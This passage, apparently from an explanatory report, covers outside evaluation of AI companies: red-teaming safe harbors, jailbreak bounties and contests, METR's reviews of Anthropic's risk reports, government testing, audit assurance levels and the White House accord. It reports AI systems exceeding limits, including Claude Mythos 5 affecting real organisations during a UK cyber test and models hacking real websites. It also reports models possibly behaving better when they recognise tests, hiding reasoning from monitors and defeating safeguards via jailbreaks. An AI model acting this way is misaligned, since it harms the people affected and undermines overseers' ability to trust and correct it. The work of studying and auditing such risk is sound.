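*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a remedy for bans on unsolicited testing, such as OpenAI's. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing in good faith, provided they follow rules on reporting flaws.

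Someone who wants help with a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and a company can't tell from the messages alone. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a proper appeal after a suspension. Independent vetting would also stop a company from admitting only researchers it expects to be friendly, but it would be slow, and it would exclude the parent or journalist who notices a problem and wants to check it that evening. For tests of everyday promises, such as crisis referrals, the danger of abuse is small enough that companies could permit them without vetting, within published limits.

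The law gives outside testers only partial protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing testers or closing their accounts, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot's advice to teenagers counts as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the rules against bypassing digital locks. It found that many of the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't have changed.

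Some tests are illegal even if the company allows them. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children could commit a serious crime if it does, so no one should run such a test without legal authorisation. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations carry out these tests.

Bug bounties give outsiders permission to attack a product, but the company chooses what each bounty covers. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that would defeat ChatGPT agent's safeguards on ten biological and chemical questions. It chose the participants and required them to keep their findings confidential. A bounty on those terms helps the company fix flaws but gives the public little evidence unless the company publishes the results.

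An unclaimed prize is evidence of safety only if the company also says how many people tried and for how long. Anthropic gave such figures for a public contest in February 2025, which had 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four people got through all eight levels. Gray Swan also gives figures for its contests. In November 2026, its participants made 5.7 million attempts across all the models and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest success rate, 0.3%. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, someone would have an even chance of success after about 230 attempts.

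The 3/*n* bound shouldn't be applied to these contests because attackers learn from each failure, so their attempts aren't independent. A bounty is better for finding out whether a determined person can defeat a safeguard, while a fixed set of scenarios is better for estimating how often ordinary users will encounter a fault.

Flaws often affect more than one company's products, but a bounty report usually goes to one company. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a shared system for sending reports to every developer that might be affected. They also wanted companies to accept reports about a much wider range of flaws. A tester who found that one chatbot missed crisis messages in Welsh could then alert every company whose chatbot might have the same flaw, and later check which had fixed it.

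## Reviews by outsiders who are let in

An outsider who tests a released product can't see the drafts, internal figures and unreleased models behind a company's safety claims. Some companies now show part of this material to invited reviewers, who then publish an opinion on it. The private material can differ from the public version in important ways. Anthropic estimated in its public Risk Report of August 2026 that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version of the same report, where the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

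Invited reviewers can also ask questions. At Larkfield, the imaginary chatbot company, a reviewer could have asked for the two chemists' notes and seen that they had tested the filter only in English.

Preparing material for an outsider can also expose a company's own oversights. In August 2026, while assembling test transcripts for the evaluator METR, Anthropic noticed a set it had overlooked in July, when it disclosed three cases of its models hacking real websites. The set included a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

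Outsiders who are not let in have to trust the reviewer, who usually sees only what the company agrees to show. Anyone relying on a review should first find out who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, and whether the company could edit the result.

### Anthropic's external-review clause

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must complete an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automated AI research) and is "significantly redacted". Otherwise, reviews are voluntary unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. A review for the trust may be private, so outsiders might never hear of it.

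Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. The reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, and should know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only in response to signs that it is being trained. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at Anthropic.

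Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid. It would rule out, for example, a team that relies "entirely" on work with AI companies for its income and standing. That is a low bar, since a team that got most of its work from those companies could still qualify.

The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so the reviewer is commenting on a decision already made. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

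Anthropic promises to ask for public comments within 30 days, but not that they will arrive by then. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report 67 and 83 days after its release. Those reviews were voluntary, and METR may have received the material later, but their timing suggests that 30 days is optimistic.

Anthropic has promised to show reviewers the whole report, except for anything it has to remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Several reviewers may divide the sections among themselves. The promise doesn't cover the evidence behind the report, so a reviewer who wants raw test results has to ask for them. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions.

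The review should cover whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. It should also assess the redactions, including whether any are relevant to a disagreement. Reviewers can't publish confidential information, such as a model's size, cost or design. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic doesn't promise to answer criticisms or change its plans in response.

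### METR's first two reviews

METR had begun reviewing Anthropic's reports before this clause existed. Its first review, a pilot in October 2025, covered a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether any staff had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic completed a checklist of assumptions that METR considered critical, but METR couldn't publish the answers.

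METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly with the argument that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might follow a simple harmful goal by something like instinct, without writing anything suspicious in its visible reasoning. It considered this unlikely, and doubted that a model as limited as Opus 4 could do much harm that way.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's feedback. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published review listed three and nine. Some of the issues in the published review were new, so the difference doesn't show exactly how many Anthropic fixed. This kind of exchange improves the report, but because the published review covers the corrected version, readers learn less about the quality of the company's first attempt.

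METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. The ones that mattered to its assessment covered estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had shared on these points. METR said its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

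In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, again reading an unredacted version and other internal material. This time METR published separate reviews of the original report, from 11 February, and the revision it received on 3 March, so readers were no longer limited to the corrected version. It recommended that people read the first review.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting claims weak. It mainly doubted Anthropic's alignment tests, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught, and suspected there was more. It recommended investigating both problems further.

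METR was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't exist before a release, so a reviewer who needs it can't give the same assurance about an unreleased model.

### The right conclusion on the wrong evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In May, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

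Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and pointed out that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought Anthropic's argument had a larger gap, because AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

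METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that was not in the original report, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the report's evidence. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed its finding that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the conclusion.

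METR had received additional non-public material, some of it through other work with Anthropic. Anthropic responded to the criticism by revising the section, and METR reviewed the revision. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, there were no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, including the staff survey, internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. A reviewer who looked only for marked redactions would have missed this omission. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have left the evidence out.

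### The November 2026 assessment

METR's most extensive work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and conducted around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It saw internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI, as well as test scores for unreleased models. It neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

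Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing for its stock market debut. The timing gave the company reason both to appear open and to worry about what METR would find.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but were very uncertain about this.

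According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

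Readers can still examine the part based on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so from this evidence alone a reader could argue that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

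On the same day, METR published its review of the August Risk Report's section on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private report's figures for one indicator. METR suggested that readers would have learned more if Anthropic had described this as "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

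It was harder to tell whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July. METR found it plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards no, according to Zinner. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that by November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

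Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much METR's work influenced the decision.

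### Whether Anthropic now has to commission a review

The November statement could make an external review mandatory for the first time, but Anthropic could argue that the duty hasn't begun because it doesn't yet have a highly capable model. The duty depends on a particular model having crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, and had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short.

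The policy also supports the opposing reading. Anthropic says the threshold is "intended to reflect our definition of highly capable models", and no single model can meet the half of the threshold that concerns the pace of progress. If the company could declare the threshold met without counting any of its models as highly capable, it could delay mandatory reviews while the risk they are meant to address was growing.

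The policy's summary of Anthropic's plans at this threshold also includes Risk Reports "subject to external review", without the condition about redactions. But according to a footnote, the summary doesn't add any separate plans, so a checker can't rely on it as a second promise.

The second condition is easier to apply. METR's November assessment suggests that readers can't properly judge the acceleration from public evidence. If the next Risk Report withholds similar evidence, Anthropic would find it hard to deny that the report is significantly redacted.

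In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay may reduce the risk, but it doesn't resolve the question about reviews.

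The next Risk Report is due by 14 February 2027. A checker can ask Anthropic whether it considers any model in that report highly capable, and whether the trust has approved a reviewer. If Anthropic commissions a review but calls it voluntary, that won't settle whether the following report requires one.

### Who controls what the public reads

METR has worked under several sets of terms, even within a single year. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October 2026 review of the August report's section on misaligned models, or remove any part of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing, and that they changed only minor points after its comments, not their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

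On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six team members have company equipment, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

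METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 ran on different terms. Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and a wide range of unpublished information. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which could then decide what unpublished information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the final public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor changes after their comments.

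METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that any of the four companies could also have left the pilot for any reason, without the public being told, before it approved the use of its information. Under terms like these, a company that expects a bad result can leave before anyone hears about it, so the published reports may give too favourable a picture of the industry.

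| Review | Company's control over publication | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March 2026 | No approval of the public report, but each company could leave silently | Unpublished information about itself |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review | Any part of it |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | METR controlled its methods and conclusions | Any unpublished information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right |
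| METR's embedded team, from October 2026 | No veto | Certain sensitive findings |
| Anthropic's external-review clause | No veto mentioned | Confidential information |

A reviewer's right to disclose redactions is useful even when the evidence stays secret. If a reviewer writes that a conclusion depends heavily on material the company removed, readers know to treat that conclusion as the reviewer's judgement. Without such a statement, they may think they have seen all the evidence. In the four-company pilot, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

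Companies have good reasons to keep some material from the public and to be careful about what evaluators hold. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems. METR reported both incidents and believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But not all redactions are made for security. Anthropic cited competition as its reason in November, and outsiders can't check whether each deleted figure would have helped a competitor.

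### Testing by governments

Government testers have the advantage of not needing AI companies' money. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US body access to major new models before and after release.

That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The US testers found that publicly known jailbreaks usually got past the built-in safeguards they tested. Anthropic could have used the findings before launch, but customers couldn't use them until the institutes published them about four weeks after the release.

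Government testers sometimes get versions of a model that customers can't use. In 2026 the UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this publicly on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, a standard practice in its cyber tests that it has since ended.

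The institute published an unfavorable finding about a leading company's model even though its own test had let the model reach the outside world. That is good evidence that the institute will report uncomfortable results. The episode also shows that outside testers can create risks, so a company that hands over a model without safeguards has reason to ask how they will contain it. The results don't show how often the model would do the same with its safeguards on.

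The US government also has a scheme that gives it up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but it has withheld the criteria, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether the tests were demanding or whether a model did well. Because 30 days is the maximum, a model could also go through the scheme with much less testing. If a company advertises that the government has tested its model, a checker should ask how long the testers had, which version they used, and whether anyone will publish the results.

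### Whether invited reviewers can afford to be candid

Critics of these arrangements worry that reviewers depend on the goodwill of the companies that let them in. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies and is unlikely to need their money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it needs access to their data, models and staff. It can't examine a company's internal records without permission, and unless a review is mandatory, the company can usually do without METR.

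METR says that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of the four-company pilot, including the option to leave silently, and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a customer or regulator might want them.

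Invited reviewers have published adverse findings about the companies that let them in. METR said in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that the company had understated its acceleration. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring after spending three weeks trying to defeat it. Anthropic maintained METR's access after the May review and expanded it five months later.

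This reply is convincing about what METR has published, because an evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would hardly have called the company's evidence inadequate. But the reply barely addresses what reviewers leave out, or reviews that a company might stop before publication. In its pilot and its March, May and November reviews, METR also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. That conclusion may have been correct. But nobody has yet seen what happens when METR tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use, so we can't tell from METR's record whether it would get the same access afterwards.

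Cotra warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Two competent reviewers could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and readers can't tell who is right if the evidence is secret. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that reviewers' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

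Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to demand METR's full report and Anthropic's other evidence. Such a demand wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. Less drastically, Anthropic could show two reviewers the same unredacted evidence and let them publish separate conclusions. It already works with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But its review clause requires only one outside reviewer for each section of a Risk Report, so readers may not get a second opinion.

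## Commissioning an independent audit and judging its worth

An invited reviewer such as METR can comment on whatever seems important in a company's safety report, while an auditor judges the company against set criteria. An audit's result is easier to use because readers can look up the criteria and see which ones the company met. But the company often chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and supplies most of the evidence, so it can influence the result.

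### The steps of an audit

An auditor first needs criteria, which can come from a law, an industry standard or the company's own policy. Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI, so a company can propose vague ones that are hard to fail. Larkfield, the imaginary chatbot company, promises that its filter will block all requests about nerve agents, and a single counterexample would show that it doesn't. If Larkfield changed this to a promise to take "reasonable steps to block" them before the auditor arrived, almost any filter would pass. An auditor can guard against this by setting its own measures of success and recording them before it sees any results.

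The scope determines which products, risks and dates the auditor examines. A company can submit only its safest product, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". For example, an audit of Anthropic's public app in late 2025 would probably have found the biological filters running, even though they were off for about 50,000 contractors. A company can also let the auditor test a special copy of the product with stricter settings than customers get. The auditor should be free to widen the scope when something looks wrong, and the report should list what the audit left out and why, including any access the company refused.

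Before work begins, the auditor should disclose its ties to the company. Brundage and colleagues say the lead auditor should own no shares in the company, the fee shouldn't depend on the findings, and the audit firm shouldn't also sell advice to the company. A company that wants a lenient auditor can approach several firms and hire the one that asks for the least, so outsiders may want to ask whether the company spoke to other firms first and why it turned them down.

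The best evidence comes from the auditor's own work, such as its own tests, or directly from the company's systems. Documents that the company selects are weaker, and a signed statement from management is weaker still. A company can withhold evidence or send too much of it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people, though the company may try to choose which people. If a company refuses an auditor's request without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. They also want companies to promise not to train models on an auditor's test questions. Auditors can plant distinctive text among the questions to help detect whether a company has broken that promise.

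Auditors rarely have time to check everything, so they take samples. Suppose a company approved 40 releases in a year and skipped a required review for two of them. An auditor who picks ten releases at random has only a 44% chance of including either of the two, and needs to check 31 to raise the chance to 95%. If the company picks the ten, the chance may be zero. An auditor who reports examining "a selection of releases" should therefore state how many were examined and who selected them.

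The auditor then writes an opinion. In financial auditing this can be clean, qualified (acceptable apart from stated exceptions) or adverse. The company usually sees a draft so that it can correct factual errors, but it can also press for softer wording. For example, "The filter failed in Welsh" might become "we identified opportunities to extend language coverage". Brundage and colleagues suggest recording the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final report so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

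Companies often have good reasons not to publish a full audit report, which might describe security holes. But a company that publishes only a summary can leave out the worst findings, and one that waits six months can say the report is about an old model. Brundage and colleagues would let a company publish only a summary if the auditor confirms that it is fair, while the board receives the full text.

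Follow-up is the step outsiders hear least about. A company can accept every recommendation without setting a date for any. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. These include measurement standards, a way to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what the auditor finds, and clear responsibility for doing so. Some bills in Congress would add legal force, but even a voluntary audit can specify who is responsible for each fix and when the auditor will retest it.

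### Four levels of assurance

Two audits may reach equally favourable conclusions after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a frontier AI company state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how confident the auditor is in its conclusion. A level doesn't indicate how safe the company is, since an auditor could be highly confident that the company's safeguards are poor.

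| Level | Time | Access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers and visible reasoning from several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
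| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across several teams | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including weights and internal messages about safety, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
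| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records, for several separately chosen teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. A typical conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. The auditor could conclude that the company followed its approval procedure for a particular release, which is close to what someone checking a safety standard wants to know, but it still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

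The two higher levels at least partly drop that assumption. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay the auditor. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. It might one day be used to check a safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the current minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example those that were within three months of the best at some point in the past year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure about both.

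One very rough estimate puts the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For the largest developers, having to reveal secrets is probably a bigger obstacle than the fee.

An audit may not fit into a single level. METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 matched AAL-2 in its length and interviews, but METR had no access to the models. When the parts of an audit belong to different levels, a reader should judge each conclusion by the evidence behind it, because fifteen interviews don't strengthen a claim about a model's behaviour if nobody tested the model.

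### Lessons from older kinds of audit

The proposal draws on industries where audits have both succeeded and failed. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A critical audit could have cost Arthur Andersen the consulting fees as well as the audit fee, and some of its auditors were judging arrangements that their colleagues had helped to design. The United States later restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited, and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

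Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator inside the company. In internal surveys, 39% of them reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. An outside evaluator with a desk at an AI company is in a better position than those employees, because the company doesn't pay the evaluator's salary. But Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects evaluators to find it hard to criticise staff they go for drinks with on Fridays.

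Computer security is a more encouraging example. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems the way a criminal would, combining small weaknesses that a checklist would treat separately. The testers can stay on good terms with the client because it usually wants to find the weaknesses before a criminal does. Audits can also spread widely, as they have in product testing, where the safety mark of the testing company UL appears on 22 billion products a year, partly because buyers and retailers look for it.

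These comparisons have limits. Food inspectors can draw on a century of science about contamination, whereas researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's hidden aims. A kettle stays the same after it passes a safety test, but an AI product can be updated the following week. Even financial auditing, a mature practice, has a poor record of detecting deliberate fraud, though much of the public believes that is its purpose. Brundage and colleagues intend the assurance levels partly to prevent the same misunderstanding about AI audits.

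### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok. Microsoft and Amazon, which have both published frontier safety frameworks, did not sign.

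Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
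4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The design resembles the way large companies check their finances, and it lets the auditor report to the board without going through the managers who run the controls. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

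The September text had no dates, but the White House published five after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column shows where an outsider would find the evidence.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal records, unless the company announces it |
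| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The contract, unless the company or auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Public pages |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Internal records, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord | Board minutes, though a missed aim breaks no promise |

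Only the roadmap has to be public, so a company could meet the second deadline by signing a contract on 31 December without telling anyone the auditor's name. According to Stan, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The companies also have to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start without finished criteria. If a board committee meets in January, it may have no audit findings to discuss. This order is reasonable for a first round, since hiring takes time and an auditor could help identify gaps in the draft standards. But an auditor that helps write the standards would later be judging its own work, as some of Enron's auditors did.

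The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September it was to assess whether the controls work. Under the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model means watching it for bad behaviour, which is different from checking whether the company would have noticed that behaviour. A company could hire a firm for either job and say it had kept its word.

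Avani Desai, the chief executive of an auditing firm, pointed out a larger gap a month earlier. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The accord also names only cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems as risks, so an auditor could cover all of them without checking how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager.

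The industry may fill these gaps itself. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a standards body in September. Companies know their own systems best, but a body they control could set criteria that all of them already meet. A reader can check for this by asking whether any member had to change anything to pass.

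None of the deadlines had arrived by 6 December, but two signatories had already announced arrangements with outsiders. Anthropic had given six METR staff access to its internal systems, and OpenAI had started a pilot with embedded assessors. Because the accord allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, either company might claim that its existing arrangement fulfils its promise. A checker should first ask whether the outsiders have agreed to test the controls described in the accord, and whether they report to the board committee.

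### What existing certificates cover

Companies can already buy several kinds of outside assurance, but most of it covers how a company is run rather than what its models do.

Anthropic has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Before issuing one, a certifier checks whether a company has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a routine for correcting problems. A company could earn one while its chatbot gave poor answers about self-harm, if it had a proper process for assessing and correcting them. The certificate's stated scope may also leave out some products, and the certifier's detailed findings normally stay private.

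In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls over matters such as security, confidentiality and privacy, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report assesses how the controls are designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. Companies usually show these reports to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

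The AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) have announced a product that pairs a SOC 2 report with a newer certificate, AIUC-1, which according to Desai adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents. It is the only product compared here that tests how an AI system behaves. Quarterly tests are an improvement on annual ones, though a company may change its model several times in a quarter. An agent that a bank builds on another company's model may also behave very differently from that company's own chatbot, so the bank's certificate is weak evidence of how the chatbot behaves.

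Anthropic's yearly procedural review comes closest to a check of a company's own safety standard. It covers the "main procedural commitments" in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic doesn't say which those are. The 200-employee rule for unredacted Risk Reports may or may not be on the list. A reviewer who accepted Anthropic's list could miss a breach of any commitment left off it.

The rules for choosing this reviewer are also looser than those for the external reviewers of Risk Reports. The clause on procedural reviews sets no conditions on conflicts of interest and doesn't require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. Anthropic may apply the stricter rules anyway, but an outsider would have to ask whether it does.

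| Product | What it tests | Does it test model behaviour? | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | No | Certificates, but not usually the findings |
| SOC 2 | Controls over security, privacy and similar matters | No | Usually confidential, for customers only |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | The same controls, plus AI agents | Yes | Desai describes the product but gives no results |
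| Anthropic's procedural review | Whether the company followed its main steps | No | None in Anthropic's policy updates up to 26 May 2026 |

Anthropic's promise of a yearly review was already in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, so at least one review should have been under way by about the middle of 2026. Anthropic's public page of policy updates lists no result from a third party up to 26 May 2026. But Anthropic never promised to publish the review, so the lack of a listed result doesn't show that it skipped one. A checker can ask for the reviewer's name, the date and the list of commitments, none of which should be secret.

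### Who should pay the auditor

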